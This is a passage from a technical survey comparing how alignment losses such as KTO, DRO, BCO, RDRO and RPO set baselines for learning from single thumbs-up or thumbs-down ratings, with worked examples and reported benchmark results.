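A wrong baseline does far more damage when nothing holds the policy near the reference. Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, studied the simplest method without such a constraint, which raises a response's log probability in proportion to r − V. For a single prompt with a finite set of responses, they proved that if V is below the behaviour policy's average reward, the trained policy does at least as well as the behaviour policy and keeps a range of responses. Once V reaches that average, the trained policy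 usually collapses onto a single response, which may not be the best one.

They then trained Llama 3.1 8B on competition mathematics, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The baseline for each problem was the average reward of eight sampled answers plus a fixed offset. They replaced the behaviour policy with the current policy every 250 steps. All seven runs with an offset of zero collapsed, while the seven with an offset of −0.1 stayed stable.

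The critical level in these results is the average reward on each prompt, so Arnal and colleagues correct the baseline separately for each prompt. With rewards of 0 and 1, a shared baseline of 0.5 would be safely below the critical level for a prompt on which 90% of responses succeed, but well above it for one on which 10% do. A baseline above the critical level affects DRO less because of its squared penalty. In the earlier table, a baseline of 1 moved A's probability only to 0.792.

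The success of a negative offset also suggests that V*(x) may not be the best baseline when data are limited. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) explains the offset as an extra term that makes the policy imitate all the logged responses, good and bad. Cao and colleagues show that, with a KL term, the offset guards against overrating responses that the log hardly covers. They guarantee that the trained policy does nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well, whereas without the offset their guarantee requires data that cover every policy the training might consider. Their offset shrinks as the number of prompts grows, and they apply it on top of a separate baseline for each prompt.

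### DRO-P and the price of the second network

Richemond and colleagues also tried to do without the value network. Substituting V^π(x), the baseline that best fits the current policy, for V(x) in the loss leaves

loss = ½ × average over prompts of the variance of (r − τ × log ratio) across responses

This version needs only the policy, but estimating a variance for a prompt requires at least two responses to it. With two, the loss becomes a comparison between them, much like the losses for preference pairs. To keep using single responses, Richemond and colleagues replaced the variance within each prompt with the variance across a minibatch of different prompts, and called the result DRO-P.

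With this substitution, DRO-P in effect gives the whole batch one baseline. But at the optimal policy, r − τ × log ratio equals V*(x), which differs between prompts. Suppose half the records in a batch come from the two-response prompt, where V* is 0.620, and half from a prompt on which every response succeeds, where V* is 1. The variance of that expression at the optimum is then 0.19², or 0.036, so training can lower the loss further by moving the policy away from the optimum.

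DRO-P produced usable policies that could beat the starting model, but Richemond and colleagues found it less competitive than DRO-V and took this as evidence that the value network is necessary. They report no win rates for DRO-P, and the gradient they printed for it may also have hurt its performance. Differentiating the batch variance gives a reward term that subtracts the batch's average reward from each reward, but the printed gradient omits this subtraction. The omission matters little in their experiments because they rescale rewards to average zero over the dataset. With raw labels of 1 and 0, however, a thumbs-down would contribute nothing to the printed gradient's reward term.

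The value network adds a third model to the policy and the frozen reference. If it is as large as the policy, it doubles the number of trainable parameters. For the largest policy Richemond and colleagues trained, with 3 billion parameters, this would mean 6 billion trainable parameters and 3 billion frozen ones, compared with 3 billion of each for KTO. Training that policy for 20,000 steps took about two days on 32 of Google's TPU v5e chips. Using one network as both the policy and the value network would save memory, but it made the results much worse.

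DRO, however, needs no extra pass over mismatched prompts and responses, and it can process one example at a time because no example's loss depends on the rest of the microbatch. Developers can discard the value network after training, so it adds no computation when the finished model runs.

Some later researchers have nonetheless preferred to avoid the second network. Yunhao Tang and Rémi Munos worked on both DRO and the 2025 paper by Tang and colleagues, which presents DRO's loss as one way to handle a single response per prompt but concentrates on two or more responses, partly because that is simpler to implement. *ShiQ* (2025) uses the name DRO for the version with a variance within each prompt and a single network, so a published result for "DRO" may not involve a learned baseline.

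### Does KTO assume a constant partition function?

Richemond and colleagues write that KTO assumes a constant partition function across the prompts in a batch. If so, KTO would use the same value of V*(x) = τ log Z(x) for easy and hard prompts in the same batch. Their claim is partly right about KTO's algorithm but wrong about the reference point as the revised KTO paper defines it.

The revised paper by Ethayarajh and colleagues defines the reference point as the KL divergence for each prompt. As the previous section showed, subtracting that exact divergence from a response's log ratio cancels the partition function at the optimum, even if the partition function varies widely between prompts. KTO's ideal reference point therefore differs from prompt to prompt without needing a value network. Richemond and colleagues may have been responding to the earlier draft of the KTO paper, in which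 the loss averaged over prompts.

Prompt dependence disappears when KTO replaces the exact divergence with one estimate for the microbatch. Even then, a shared reference point amounts to treating the KL divergence as constant, which is a different assumption from a constant Z(x). Compare three prompts, each with two equally likely responses under the reference policy and τ = 1:

| Prompt | V* | Policy's average reward | KL divergence |
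|---|---|---|---|
| Both responses good | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| One good, one bad | 0.620 | 0.731 | 0.111 |
| Both responses bad | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first and last prompts have identical KL divergences, even though their values of V* differ as much as these rewards allow. Using the average divergence of 0.037 for every prompt shifts the reference point by at most 0.074, while using the average V* of 0.540 would shift the baseline by up to 0.540. On these prompts, KTO's approximation therefore causes much smaller errors than the one Richemond and colleagues attribute to it.

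The advantage shrinks when τ is small. At τ = 0.1, if 1% of the reference policy's responses to a prompt are good, the KL divergence at the optimum is 4.56, because the policy has to change a great deal to succeed on that prompt. If 90% are good, the divergence is 0.11, so no single number suits both prompts.

Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that a shift in reward that depends only on the prompt can change the values KTO's sigmoid assigns to responses if the reference point stays fixed, even though the shift doesn't affect the optimal policy or pairwise preferences. They use this to argue that preferences alone don't determine how much people value a response. The result also supports their critics here, because it means that a reference point that doesn't vary with the prompt leaves part of the prompt's difficulty in each response's value.

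A misplaced reference point in KTO makes individual updates too strong or too weak, but the label still determines their direction, whereas a misplaced baseline in DRO can reverse an update. An accurate baseline for each prompt therefore matters more for DRO than for KTO, and DRO-P's poor results are weak evidence that KTO's shared reference point does comparable harm.

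## Baselines computed from the data without a value network

DRO needs a second network for its baseline, and KTO needs an extra forward pass over mismatched pairs. Several other methods calculate a baseline from numbers already available, mainly the labels and log ratios of the logged responses.

When responses are compared in pairs, the comparison supplies the baseline. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (2025) proves that DPO's gradient, averaged over all pairs of logged responses to a prompt, equals the gradient of a loss with two parts. The first part raises or lowers each response's log probability in proportion to its chance of beating another response minus one half. These scores average zero, so the one half acts as a baseline. The second part keeps the log ratios of any two responses close together and doesn't use the labels. A response with a thumbs-up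 isn't compared with another response, so something else has to replace the one half.

### Ratings as a classification problem

Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, proposed binary classifier optimization (BCO), which treats the policy as a classifier of its own training data. The classifier's score for a response is s = β × log ratio, and σ(s) is its estimate of the chance that the response got a thumbs-up. The loss is cross-entropy, the usual loss for training a classifier:

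−log σ(s) for a thumbs-up

−log σ(−s) for a thumbs-down

Each term involves a single response, so the method doesn't need pairs. Jung and colleagues connect it to DPO by proving that, for a preferred response with score s_w and a rejected one with score s_l,

−log σ(s_w − s_l) < −log σ(s_w) − log σ(−s_l)

The left side is the DPO loss and the right side is the cross-entropy. Because 1/σ(z) = 1 + exp(−z), the right side is the logarithm of

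(1 + exp(−s_w)) × (1 + exp(s_l)) = 1 + exp(−(s_w − s_l)) + exp(−s_w) + exp(s_l)

The DPO loss is the logarithm of only the first two terms. The last two terms are always positive, so cross-entropy is always larger than the DPO loss, and lowering cross-entropy lowers an upper bound on the DPO loss.

The cross-entropy can be far above the DPO loss that it bounds. If the preferred response scores 3 and the rejected response scores 1, the DPO loss is only 0.127, because the preferred response scores much higher. The cross-entropy is 1.362, and nearly all of it comes from the rejected response, because that response's score is above zero.

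### Where to put the dividing line

Subtracting the same number δ from both scores doesn't change the DPO loss, which depends only on their difference. It does change the two surplus terms, which become exp(−(s_w − δ)) and exp(s_l − δ). Their product doesn't depend on δ, so their sum is smallest when they are equal, which happens at

δ = (s_w + s_l) / 2

In the example δ is 2, and the cross-entropy falls from 1.362 to 0.627.

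This derivation gives a separate δ for each pair. Unpaired data don't show which responses belong together, so BCO uses one δ for all prompts, halfway between the average scores of thumbs-up and thumbs-down responses. BCO smooths δ with a moving average across batches. The ceiling still holds for any constant δ, but it is no longer as tight as possible for each prompt. KTO makes a similar compromise by sharing one reference point across a microbatch.

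Jung and colleagues argue that KTO's estimator holds back training because it replaces negative averages with zero. If the reference policy wrote the logged responses, their average log ratio is −KL(π_ref ‖ π), which starts at zero and falls as the policy learns. A reference point that can't go below zero then ends up above this average. But KTO's estimator is meant to approximate a different average, taken over the policy's own responses, which can't be negative, so the dispute is about which average the sigmoid should be centred on.

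BCO and KTO also weight examples differently. If a thumbs-up response scores 3 below the baseline, its weight in the gradient, leaving out the common factor β, is 0.953 under BCO and 0.045 under KTO. BCO therefore gives the most weight to the good responses that the policy has made least likely, while KTO gives them almost none. Jung and colleagues consider this an advantage of BCO. With real users it is also a risk, because a wrongly labelled response can get the same large weight.

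An even simpler baseline is the average log ratio over the whole batch. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (Jindal, Sang et al., 2025) uses it in ELBO-KTO, a version of KTO for diffusion language models, which start from a fully masked response and fill in the tokens over several steps rather than from left to right. Nobody can compute the exact probability of a response from these models, so the method estimates a lower bound on its logarithm (the ELBO) by masking random parts of the response and measuring how well the model restores them. KTO's mismatched pairs would require many more of these estimates, whereas the batch average reuses the ones that training already needs.

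Jindal and colleagues compared training with this baseline to training without one. They trained LLaDA-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter diffusion model, on about 13,500 single ratings and measured its win rate against the original model, counting a tie as half a win.

| β | Learning rate | No baseline | Batch mean | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 60.63 | 65.90 | 5.27 |
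| 0.2 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 57.40 | 64.73 | 7.33 |
| 0.2 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 55.46 | 64.80 | 9.34 |

The 90% confidence interval for the best model extends about two points either way, so the gains are larger than the sampling error. They are also much larger than the 0.4 points that Ethayarajh and colleagues gained on AlpacaEval 2 by estimating KTO's reference point instead of fixing it at zero.

The theory behind the batch mean is less convincing than the results. Jindal and colleagues prove that no other shared baseline leaves less variance in the centred log ratios, but this variance is only the random error in the ELBO estimates. Their lemma also allows adding any fixed constant to the batch mean, so it doesn't determine where the baseline should be. With eight examples per batch and independent random draws, their formula implies that the batch mean removes only one eighth of this variance. An ordinary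 language model gives exact log ratios, so it doesn't have this error.

A likelier explanation, which they also give, is that centring keeps responses on the steep part of the sigmoid. The table fits this, because the gain rises with β, which makes the sigmoid flatten sooner, and with the learning rate, which moves the log ratios further. But the experiment doesn't compare the batch mean with KTO's estimator or with a baseline for each prompt.

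When the labels are balanced, the batch mean and BCO's midpoint are equal. In the earlier four-example KTO microbatch, the thumbs-up responses had log ratios of 14 and 1, and the thumbs-down responses had −11 and 9. Both baselines are 3.25, compared with KTO's 4. If each thumbs-down record appeared three times, the batch mean would drop to 1.125, but the midpoint would stay at 3.25 because it gives each class equal weight.

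Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026) nevertheless object in *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* that BCO's δ drifts towards the more common label. Their criticism applies to code that pools all the scores in a batch, not to the published formula, which they also reproduce. They propose keeping a separate moving average for each class and taking the midpoint of the two.

BCO and KTO were also compared on training a model to write like a particular user. That user's texts counted as thumbs-up and other users' texts as thumbs-down. BCO scored higher than KTO on all five writing tasks, by 0.002 to 0.017 on measures of word overlap that run from 0 to 1. On most of these measures, plain fine-tuning on the user's own texts did slightly better than either method, probably because other people's texts don't represent bad writing well.

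### When the two labels come from different prompts

BCO's cross-entropy loss bounds the DPO loss only if the thumbs-up and thumbs-down prompts follow the same distribution. The proof implicitly assumes this because it starts from pairs, in which the preferred and rejected responses answer the same prompts, and then splits each pair into two separate cross-entropy terms. In real logs, the two distributions usually differ because a model does well on some kinds of prompt and badly on others.

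The first version of the BCO paper corrects for this by weighting each thumbs-down response by

(chance of a thumbs-up given the prompt) / (chance of a thumbs-down given the prompt)

Suppose a log contains 100 ratings of coding answers, 80 of them thumbs-up, and 100 ratings of factual answers, 20 of them thumbs-up. The thumbs-down records are then 20 coding and 80 factual. Giving each thumbs-down a weight of 4 on a coding prompt and 0.25 on a factual one makes these records count as 80 coding and 20 factual, the same mix as the thumbs-up records. Without the weights, the classifier can lower its loss by giving all factual answers lower scores. If one label is more common overall, the exact ratio has an extra factor that is the same for every prompt.

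To estimate these chances, Jung and colleagues turn each prompt into a vector with a frozen text-embedding model of 137 million parameters and fit logistic regressions that predict the label from the vector. This takes little computation and happens once, before training. This form of BCO therefore learns to predict how often a prompt's responses get a thumbs-up, which is the average reward that DRO's value network would learn first. BCO uses the prediction as a weight but still measures every response against the same δ.

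In the example, the weights reduce factual prompts from half of the training signal to a fifth, although the model most needs to improve on those prompts. Weighting the thumbs-up records instead would do the opposite. Jung and colleagues tried this, and it gave the best results on one dataset, but on another it did worse than using no weights.

Their tests on UltraFeedback kept only the responses that a single model had written, so the two labels came from quite different prompts. A helpfulness score of 5 counted as a thumbs-up and anything lower as a thumbs-down. With responses from GPT-3.5 Turbo, the conversational prompts had a fair balance of labels, while the question-answering prompts had far fewer thumbs-up. Jung and colleagues trained StableLM 2, a 1.6-billion-parameter model, and measured its win rate against GPT-3.5 Turbo's responses:

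| Loss | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, δ = 0 | 12.18% |
| With the shift δ | 13.75% |
| With prompt weights | 14.84% |
| With both (BCO) | 16.16% |

The last row uses the average of eight regressions. With one regression, the win rate was 14.60%, less than a percentage point above the shift alone, so much of the benefit depends on how well the method estimates the weights. These figures are somewhat uncertain because the paper's text instead gives 21.59% for one regression and 25.09% for eight.

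Across two base models and three sets of responses, BCO with prompt weights always did better than BCO without them. KTO failed to improve StableLM on two of the three sets. A different weight, which is largest for prompts whose label is hard to predict, also did better than KTO and unweighted BCO. This suggests that much of the gain comes from giving less weight to ratings that mostly reflect the kind of prompt, and that the two distributions may not need to match exactly.

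Another experiment varied the share of prompts that the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data had in common. At a share of 0.25, KTO and unweighted BCO both did worse than the starting model on instruction-following tasks from the FLAN collection, while weighted BCO still did better. On conversations from ShareGPT, the weights helped most when the share was high, which is harder to explain because they should have had the least to correct there.

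The version that Jung and colleagues published at the ACL conference in July 2025 leaves out the prompt weights and tests the shift on four newer models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. On split preference pairs from two datasets, BCO did better than KTO and about as well as DPO. Another test uses HelpSteer2, which has two responses per prompt, each scored for helpfulness. BCO and KTO learned from thumbs labels based on these scores, with 4 as the threshold for a thumbs-up, and DPO learned which of the two responses scored higher. BCO beat DPO on all four models, while KTO beat DPO only on the smaller ones. The thumbs labels can show that both responses to a prompt are poor, which a comparison leaves out. But every prompt had two responses, so the conference version doesn't test the case that the weights were designed for.

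### Dividing by the approval rate

Another group of methods starts from a different target. Instead of maximising a reward, they train the policy to write responses in the same proportions as the ones that got a thumbs-up. Let a(x,y) be the chance that response y gets a thumbs-up, and let a(x) be the average of this chance over the reference policy's responses to prompt x. If the reference policy wrote the data, Bayes' rule gives the target policy directly:

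target(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × a(x,y) / a(x)

The correct log ratio is therefore log a(x,y) − log a(x). This is the KL-regularised optimum for a reward of log a(x,y) with τ = 1, and its partition function Z(x) is a(x), the prompt's approval rate. Unlike the general Z(x), a(x) can be estimated by counting ratings.

Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues (2026), in *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment*, build a loss on this idea, which they call RDRO. It replaces a(x) with one number α for all prompts, which they set to the share of thumbs-up ratings in the dataset. If l is the log ratio, the loss is

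(1 + α) log(1 + exp(l)) − l for a thumbs-up

(1 − α) log(1 + exp(l)) for a thumbs-down

The gradient for a thumbs-up response shrinks to zero when the response becomes 1/α times as likely as under the reference policy (2.56 times at α = 0.39), and reverses beyond that point. Therefore, α also limits how far the policy can move, and the method needs no separate KL penalty.

The limit fixes a problem with an earlier method by Higuchi and Suzuki, direct density ratio optimization (DDRO). DDRO models how much more likely a response is among thumbs-down data than among thumbs-up data. This ratio is infinite for a response that only gets thumbs-down, and in practice it caused spikes in the gradient. DDRO controls the spikes by passing the loss through another function, but it then loses its guarantee of reaching the target as the data grow. RDRO keeps that guarantee because its ratio can't exceed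 1/α.

The guarantee depends on every prompt having the same approval rate, which is another form of shared baseline. Suppose α is 0.39 and every response to some easy prompt has a 90% chance of a thumbs-up. The correct log ratio is zero for all of them, but the loss is lowest when each response is 0.9/0.39, or 2.3, times as likely as before. The policy can't do that because its probabilities must add to one. Takahashi and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption can fail on their own datasets and suggest predicting α from the prompt with a small model. That would bring back a learned baseline, though one that needs much less compute than DRO's.

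The comparison between RDRO and KTO uses two datasets. One has a single rated response per prompt, with 39% of the ratings positive. The other consists of preference pairs split into separate examples. The scores are win rates against GPT-4 Turbo, adjusted for length and averaged over three runs.

| Model | KTO, one response | RDRO, one response | KTO, split pairs | RDRO, split pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
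| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | 5.2 | 5.6 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B | 7.9 | 8.9 | 8.2 | 8.8 |
| Llama 3, 3B | 9.9 | 12.6 | 12.8 | 12.7 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 9.3 | 17.3 | 13.9 | 17.1 |

RDRO's lead is largest with one response per prompt, where its gains on the two Llama models are statistically significant. This is one of the few direct comparisons on strictly unpaired data, but it doesn't show that RDRO has the better baseline. The two losses differ in several ways, and both use a shared number. All the methods used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, a tenth of the starting value that Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest for KTO. On the single-response data, KTO scores lower with the 8-billion-parameter Llama model than with the 3-billion one, so it may have been poorly tuned there.

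### Estimating Z(x) from logged responses

A more direct approach is to estimate Z(x) separately for each prompt from whatever responses the log contains. Faye and colleagues, who criticise DRO's value network as unstable, do this in reward partitioning optimization (RPO). RPO keeps only the terms of the sum that belong to logged responses:

Ẑ(x) = Σ over logged responses y_j to x of π_ref(y_j|x) exp(r_j/τ)

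V̂(x) = τ log Ẑ(x)

The policy then learns by squared error to match this target for each response:

target log ratio = (r − V̂(x)) / τ

If the log contained every possible response, the estimate would be exact. In the earlier two-response example, the estimate gives Z = 1.859 and the correct policy.

With one response per prompt, the sum has a single term:

1. Ẑ(x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r/τ)
2. V̂(x) = τ log π_ref(y|x) + r
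3. target log ratio = (r − τ log π_ref(y|x) − r) / τ = −log π_ref(y|x)

The reward cancels, and adding log π_ref(y|x) to the target log ratio gives a target log probability of zero, which is a probability of 1. The loss becomes ½ (log π(y|x))², so training raises the probability of every logged response, whether users liked it or not. RPO then amounts to imitating the logged responses, with the strongest push on those with the lowest probability under the policy.

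More responses per prompt solve only part of this problem. The target probabilities always add to one over the logged responses, which leaves no probability for any other response. For example, if two responses have 100 tokens each and the reference policy gives their tokens an average probability of one half, each response has a log probability of about −69.3. With rewards of 1 and −1 and τ = 1, the target probabilities are 0.881 and 0.119, and the target log ratios are 69.2 and 67.2. The difference of 2 is correct, but both targets are enormous, and training toward them would raise the log probability of the bad response almost as much as that of the good one.

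Faye and colleagues recognise that V̂(x) can be wrong when a prompt has few responses or the responses are similar, and that the method can't extrapolate beyond the observed data. They don't discuss prompts with only one response. They report that language-model judges preferred RPO to KTO and DRO on UltraFeedback, where prompts can have several responses.

A possible correction is to treat the logged responses as a random sample from the reference policy, so that Ẑ(x) is the average of exp(r_j/τ), without the π_ref factor. With one response, this gives V̂(x) = r and a target log ratio of zero, so the policy never changes. The first estimate trains the policy to imitate every response. Both estimates fail because they compute the baseline from only the reward that is then compared with it.

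### Scoring new responses from the reference policy

The corrected estimate works once a prompt has enough responses, and a developer can generate more. A*-PO, a method from 2025, samples several responses to each prompt from the reference policy, scores them and computes

V̂(x) = τ log [ average of exp(r_j/τ) ]

V*(x) depends only on the reference policy and the reward, and neither changes during training. The sampling can therefore happen once, in advance.

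The number of samples needed depends on τ. Suppose that 1% of the reference policy's responses to a prompt are good, and that good responses have reward 1 and the rest have reward 0. At τ = 0.1, V* is 0.540. Eight samples contain no good response 92% of the time, which gives an estimate of 0. If exactly one of the eight is good, the estimate is 0.792. At τ = 1, V* is only 0.017, so missing the good responses causes little error.

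Quantile Reward Policy Optimization, also from 2025, changes the reward so that Z(x) is known in advance. It replaces each reward with its quantile, meaning the share of the reference policy's responses to the same prompt that score no higher. If no two responses tie, these quantiles spread evenly between 0 and 1 for every prompt, and

Z = τ × (exp(1/τ) − 1)

At τ = 1 this is 1.718 for every prompt, easy or hard. A single shared baseline is then exactly right, because the quantile already accounts for the prompt's difficulty. Thumbs labels don't satisfy the condition, because they have only two possible values and nearly all responses tie. The method therefore needs finer scores.

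Both methods need a reward for responses that no user has seen, which a log of thumbs ratings can't provide. An automatic checker can supply it for mathematics or code, but for open-ended chat, a developer would first have to train a reward model on the ratings. That would bring back a second network, though only for scoring responses before and during training.

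## What each loss is trying to reach

KTO and DRO differ in where they push a response's log ratio, so a better baseline alone would not make them equivalent. BCO's cross-entropy loss differs from both in this respect.

### A response that users disagree about

Suppose that a share q of users would give a particular response a thumbs-up and the rest would give it a thumbs-down. Write l for its log ratio and s for σ(β(l − z₀)). In KTO, a thumbs-up then costs λ_D(1 − s) and a thumbs-down costs λ_U s, because 1 − σ(−z) = σ(z). Averaged over users, the loss is

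qλ_D(1 − s) + (1 − q)λ_U s = qλ_D − [qλ_D − (1 − q)λ_U] s

This is a straight line in s. If the square bracket is positive, a higher log ratio always lowers the loss, and if it is negative, a lower one does. The bracket is positive when

q > λ_U / (λ_D + λ_U)

With the default weights of 1, the threshold is 50%. If λ_U were 2.25, the loss aversion that Tversky and Kahneman measured, the threshold would be 69%, and KTO would push down a response that 60% of users like. Neither z₀ nor β affects the threshold. The log ratio has no finite target, because the loss keeps falling as s approaches 0 or 1, and s can't reach either at a finite log ratio.

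DRO averages a squared error over the same ratings, with 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 for a thumbs-down. For a fixed baseline, the error is smallest at

l = (q − V(x)) / τ

Cross-entropy is lowest when σ(βl) equals q, so its target is the log-odds of approval divided by β:

l = (1/β) log [ q / (1 − q) ]

BCO's shift adds a constant to this. To compare the three, suppose a prompt has two responses, A and B, that are equally likely under the reference policy. A has 90% approval and B has 60%. With τ = 1, the correct baseline V* is 0.761.

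| Loss | Target log ratio for A (q = 0.9) | Target log ratio for B (q = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| KTO, equal weights | No limit, upward | No limit, upward, with a quarter of A's push at the same s |
| DRO, τ = 1 | 0.139 | −0.161 |
| Cross-entropy, β = 0.1, no shift | 22.0 | 4.1 |

DRO lowers B even though most users like it, because A is better. The cross-entropy targets can't be reached here, since a response that starts at 50% probability can't have a log ratio above 0.693. With the right shift for each prompt, cross-entropy would reach a KL-regularised optimum, but the reward would be the log-odds of approval. An improvement from 98% to 99% approval would then count about 18 times as much as one from 50% to 51%, whereas DRO counts them equally.

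These finite targets depend on the loss averaging over many ratings of the same response. A log usually has only one rating per response, so the observed share of thumbs-up ratings is 0 or 1. Cross-entropy then has no finite target for that record, while DRO's target for a thumbs-up is still (1 − V(x))/τ. In all three methods, the policy can approximate q only by treating similar responses alike.

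### The same gap on an easy and a hard prompt

KTO compares a response's approval with a fixed threshold, whereas DRO compares it with the approval of other responses to the same prompt. Adding a harder prompt, on which A has 40% approval and B has 10%, shows how this difference affects the trained policy. Both responses appear equally often in the log, β is 0.1, and KTO uses the exact KL divergence for each prompt as its reference point.

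| Prompt | Approval of A and B | A's final probability, DRO (τ = 1) | A's final probability, KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% and 60% | 57% | about 80% |
| Hard | 40% and 10% | 57% | 100% |

DRO gives the same result on both prompts because the approval gap between the responses is 30 points each time, and the baseline accounts for the difference in overall approval. On the easy prompt, KTO pushes both responses up, but their probabilities must add to one, so they settle near 80% and 20%, roughly in proportion to the net pushes of 0.8 and 0.2. On the hard prompt, KTO pushes both responses down, B much harder than A, and A ends up with all the probability.

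This example supports the objection by Richemond and colleagues, which they don't prove, that KTO produces suboptimal policies. However, a constant partition function isn't the reason. With approval as the reward, a KL-regularised optimum would give A a probability of 80% on the easy prompt only if τ were 0.22, and 100% on the hard prompt only as τ approached zero. No single value of τ, the weight on the penalty for leaving the reference policy, fits both results, even though KTO had an exact reference point for each prompt.

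KTO's result also depends on how often each response appears in the log. If B made up 90% of the easy prompt's records, KTO would settle at a probability of about 31% for A, below its starting probability, even though users prefer A. DRO's optimum for A would remain at 57%, because its squared error can be minimized for each response separately.

All of this makes KTO suboptimal for the standard objective, but Ethayarajh and colleagues had a slightly different one, which was to maximise the value people get from each response. A fixed standard has some appeal here because a real model has many possible responses besides A and B. If users dislike both logged answers to a hard prompt, pushing both down moves probability to answers nobody has rated, such as an admission that the model doesn't know. Those answers could also be worse, and we can't tell from the ratings.

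### Does KTO ignore mislabelled examples?

Ethayarajh and colleagues defend KTO with three theoretical results. Their Proposition 4.1 states that KTO's update for a response shrinks to zero as the response's log ratio goes to plus or minus infinity. This follows from the factor σ(1 − σ) in the gradient weight and needs no assumption about the data. They suggest that a thumbs-up response with a very negative log ratio may be mislabeled, so KTO avoids fitting noise by ignoring it. Unlike the proposition, this argument does depend on an assumption about the data.

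At β = 0.1, a thumbs-up response whose log ratio is 50 below the reference point gets 2.7% of the maximum weight. But every log ratio starts at zero, so a response wrongly labeled thumbs-up starts with the maximum weight and loses it only if training on other examples makes that response less likely. On a 500-token response, −50 is an average change of 0.1 per token, so KTO may learn almost nothing from a long response that it would have learned from if it had been shorter.

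Wrong labels may also be most common where KTO offers no such protection. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025), 12 language models rated single responses ten times each. The most consistent models gave their most common score only 70–80% of the time, and some models only 40–50%. Scores also bunched near the top of the scale, with several models giving an average of 7 to 8 out of 10 to responses that had lost a comparison. When a developer uses a cutoff to turn such scores into thumbs labels, the labels most likely to flip are those of responses that score near the cutoff. Nothing suggests that these responses would have extreme log ratios, and KTO's gradient weight is largest near the reference point.

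Ethayarajh and colleagues concede that KTO can underfit. A good response may have a very low log ratio because it is hard to learn, and KTO will ignore it just as it ignores a wrong label. They recommend a lower β and more passes over the data. But at β = 0.01, the response 50 below the reference point gets 94% of the maximum weight, so lowering β also removes most of the protection against noise. In their tests, GSM8K scores were 54.0 at β = 0.01, 53.5 at 0.1 and 45.0 at 0.5, which is consistent with underfitting at higher β. BIG-Bench Hard scores at the same settings were 49.8, 52.6 and 51.8, which do not show this pattern.

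### Random flips and one-sided errors

The approval threshold gives KTO a better argument for robustness to noise. Suppose 20% of all ratings flip at random. A response with 90% approval then appears to have 74%, and one with 60% appears to have 56%. Both are still above 50%, so KTO pushes both responses in the same direction, at 60% of the original strength.

*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version for preference pairs. A loss is symmetric if its values at z and −z add to the same constant for every z. The sigmoid loss 1 − σ(z) is symmetric, but cross-entropy isn't. With a symmetric loss and error rates below one half, any two reward functions rank in the same order under noisy labels as under clean ones, so the best one stays the same.

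Their proof also covers errors that favour one side, because swapping the two responses in a pair flips its label, which evens out the two error rates. This doesn't work for single ratings, because there is no second response to swap. If 20% of dissatisfied users give a thumbs-up out of politeness and satisfied users make no mistakes, a true approval rate of q is observed as 0.2 + 0.8q, so KTO's threshold drops from 50% to 37.5% true approval. Unequal λ weights cause a similar problem even when errors are random. With λ_D = 2, the threshold is 33% on clean labels, but 20% random flips lower it to a true approval of 22%.

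DRO handles polite users better than KTO does. Its baseline absorbs the constant 0.2, and the factor of 0.8 only shrinks the differences between responses, so lowering τ from 1 to 0.8 would restore the policy learned from clean labels. Random flips also shrink these differences without reversing them. Nishimori and colleagues prove that a reward that ranks responses correctly is enough for the KL-regularised policy to beat the reference policy on average. KTO is therefore not clearly more robust than DRO when error rates are the same for every response. If users are more forgiving of some kinds of response than others, neither loss can correct for it.

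### Equal preferences, different values

An earlier result, Theorem 4.2 in the KTO paper, shows that shifting all of a prompt's rewards by the same amount can change the responses' values without changing how often people prefer one response to another. For example, if two responses to one prompt have rewards of 1 and 0, and two responses to another have rewards of 3 and 2, then under the Bradley-Terry model people prefer the higher-reward response 73% of the time on both prompts. But with a logistic value function and a reference point of zero, the values are 0.731 and 0.500 on the first prompt and 0.953 and 0.881 on the second.

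A reference point equal to the prompt's average reward would shift along with the rewards and leave the values unchanged. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to KTO as the paper defines it, with a separate reference point for each prompt.

Ethayarajh and colleagues use the theorem to explain why KTO's lead over DPO was larger with human judges than with GPT-4. They trained Mistral 7B on OpenAssistant with each method and compared its answers with the dataset's own. Human judges preferred KTO's answers 72.9% of the time and DPO's 62.1%, a lead of 10.8 points. With GPT-4 as the judge, the rates were 65.2% and 60.0%, a lead of 5.2 points. There were only 214 human comparisons per method, so sampling error could easily explain the difference between the two leads.

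### Majority rule

Theorem 4.3 covers the case of one prompt with two responses, where a share p of users, above one half, prefers response a and the rest prefer b. Once the pairs are split, a has an approval rate of p and b has 1 − p. With equal weights, the optimal KTO policy always produces a, as the approval threshold implies. The optimal DPO policy can still produce b more often if the reference policy favours b strongly enough.

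For example, let p = 0.6 and β = 0.1, and let the reference policy write b 100 times as often as a. DPO multiplies the odds of a by (0.6/0.4)^10, or about 58, which raises its probability from about 1% to 37%. KTO raises it to 100%. Ethayarajh and colleagues present this as an advantage of KTO in the worst case. But DPO's result follows from the standard objective, which penalises large moves away from the reference policy. DRO would also stay close to the reference policy, multiplying the odds by only 1.22 at τ = 1.

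KTO's optimum is the same at p = 0.51, so even with a bare majority, the optimal policy never produces the response the minority prefers. The KTO paper's impact statement acknowledges that majority rule conflicts with many theories of fairness and could make preferences more uniform if developers used KTO widely. In practice, training stops long before this optimum, and the theorem doesn't describe how a network balances many different prompts.

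Their practical advice follows from these results. They expect DPO to do better on preference data with little noise and few contradictions, because KTO may underfit it, and KTO to do better on noisier data. They suggest this explains KTO's good results on public datasets, but they don't test it by varying the amount of noise.

### Changing the curve

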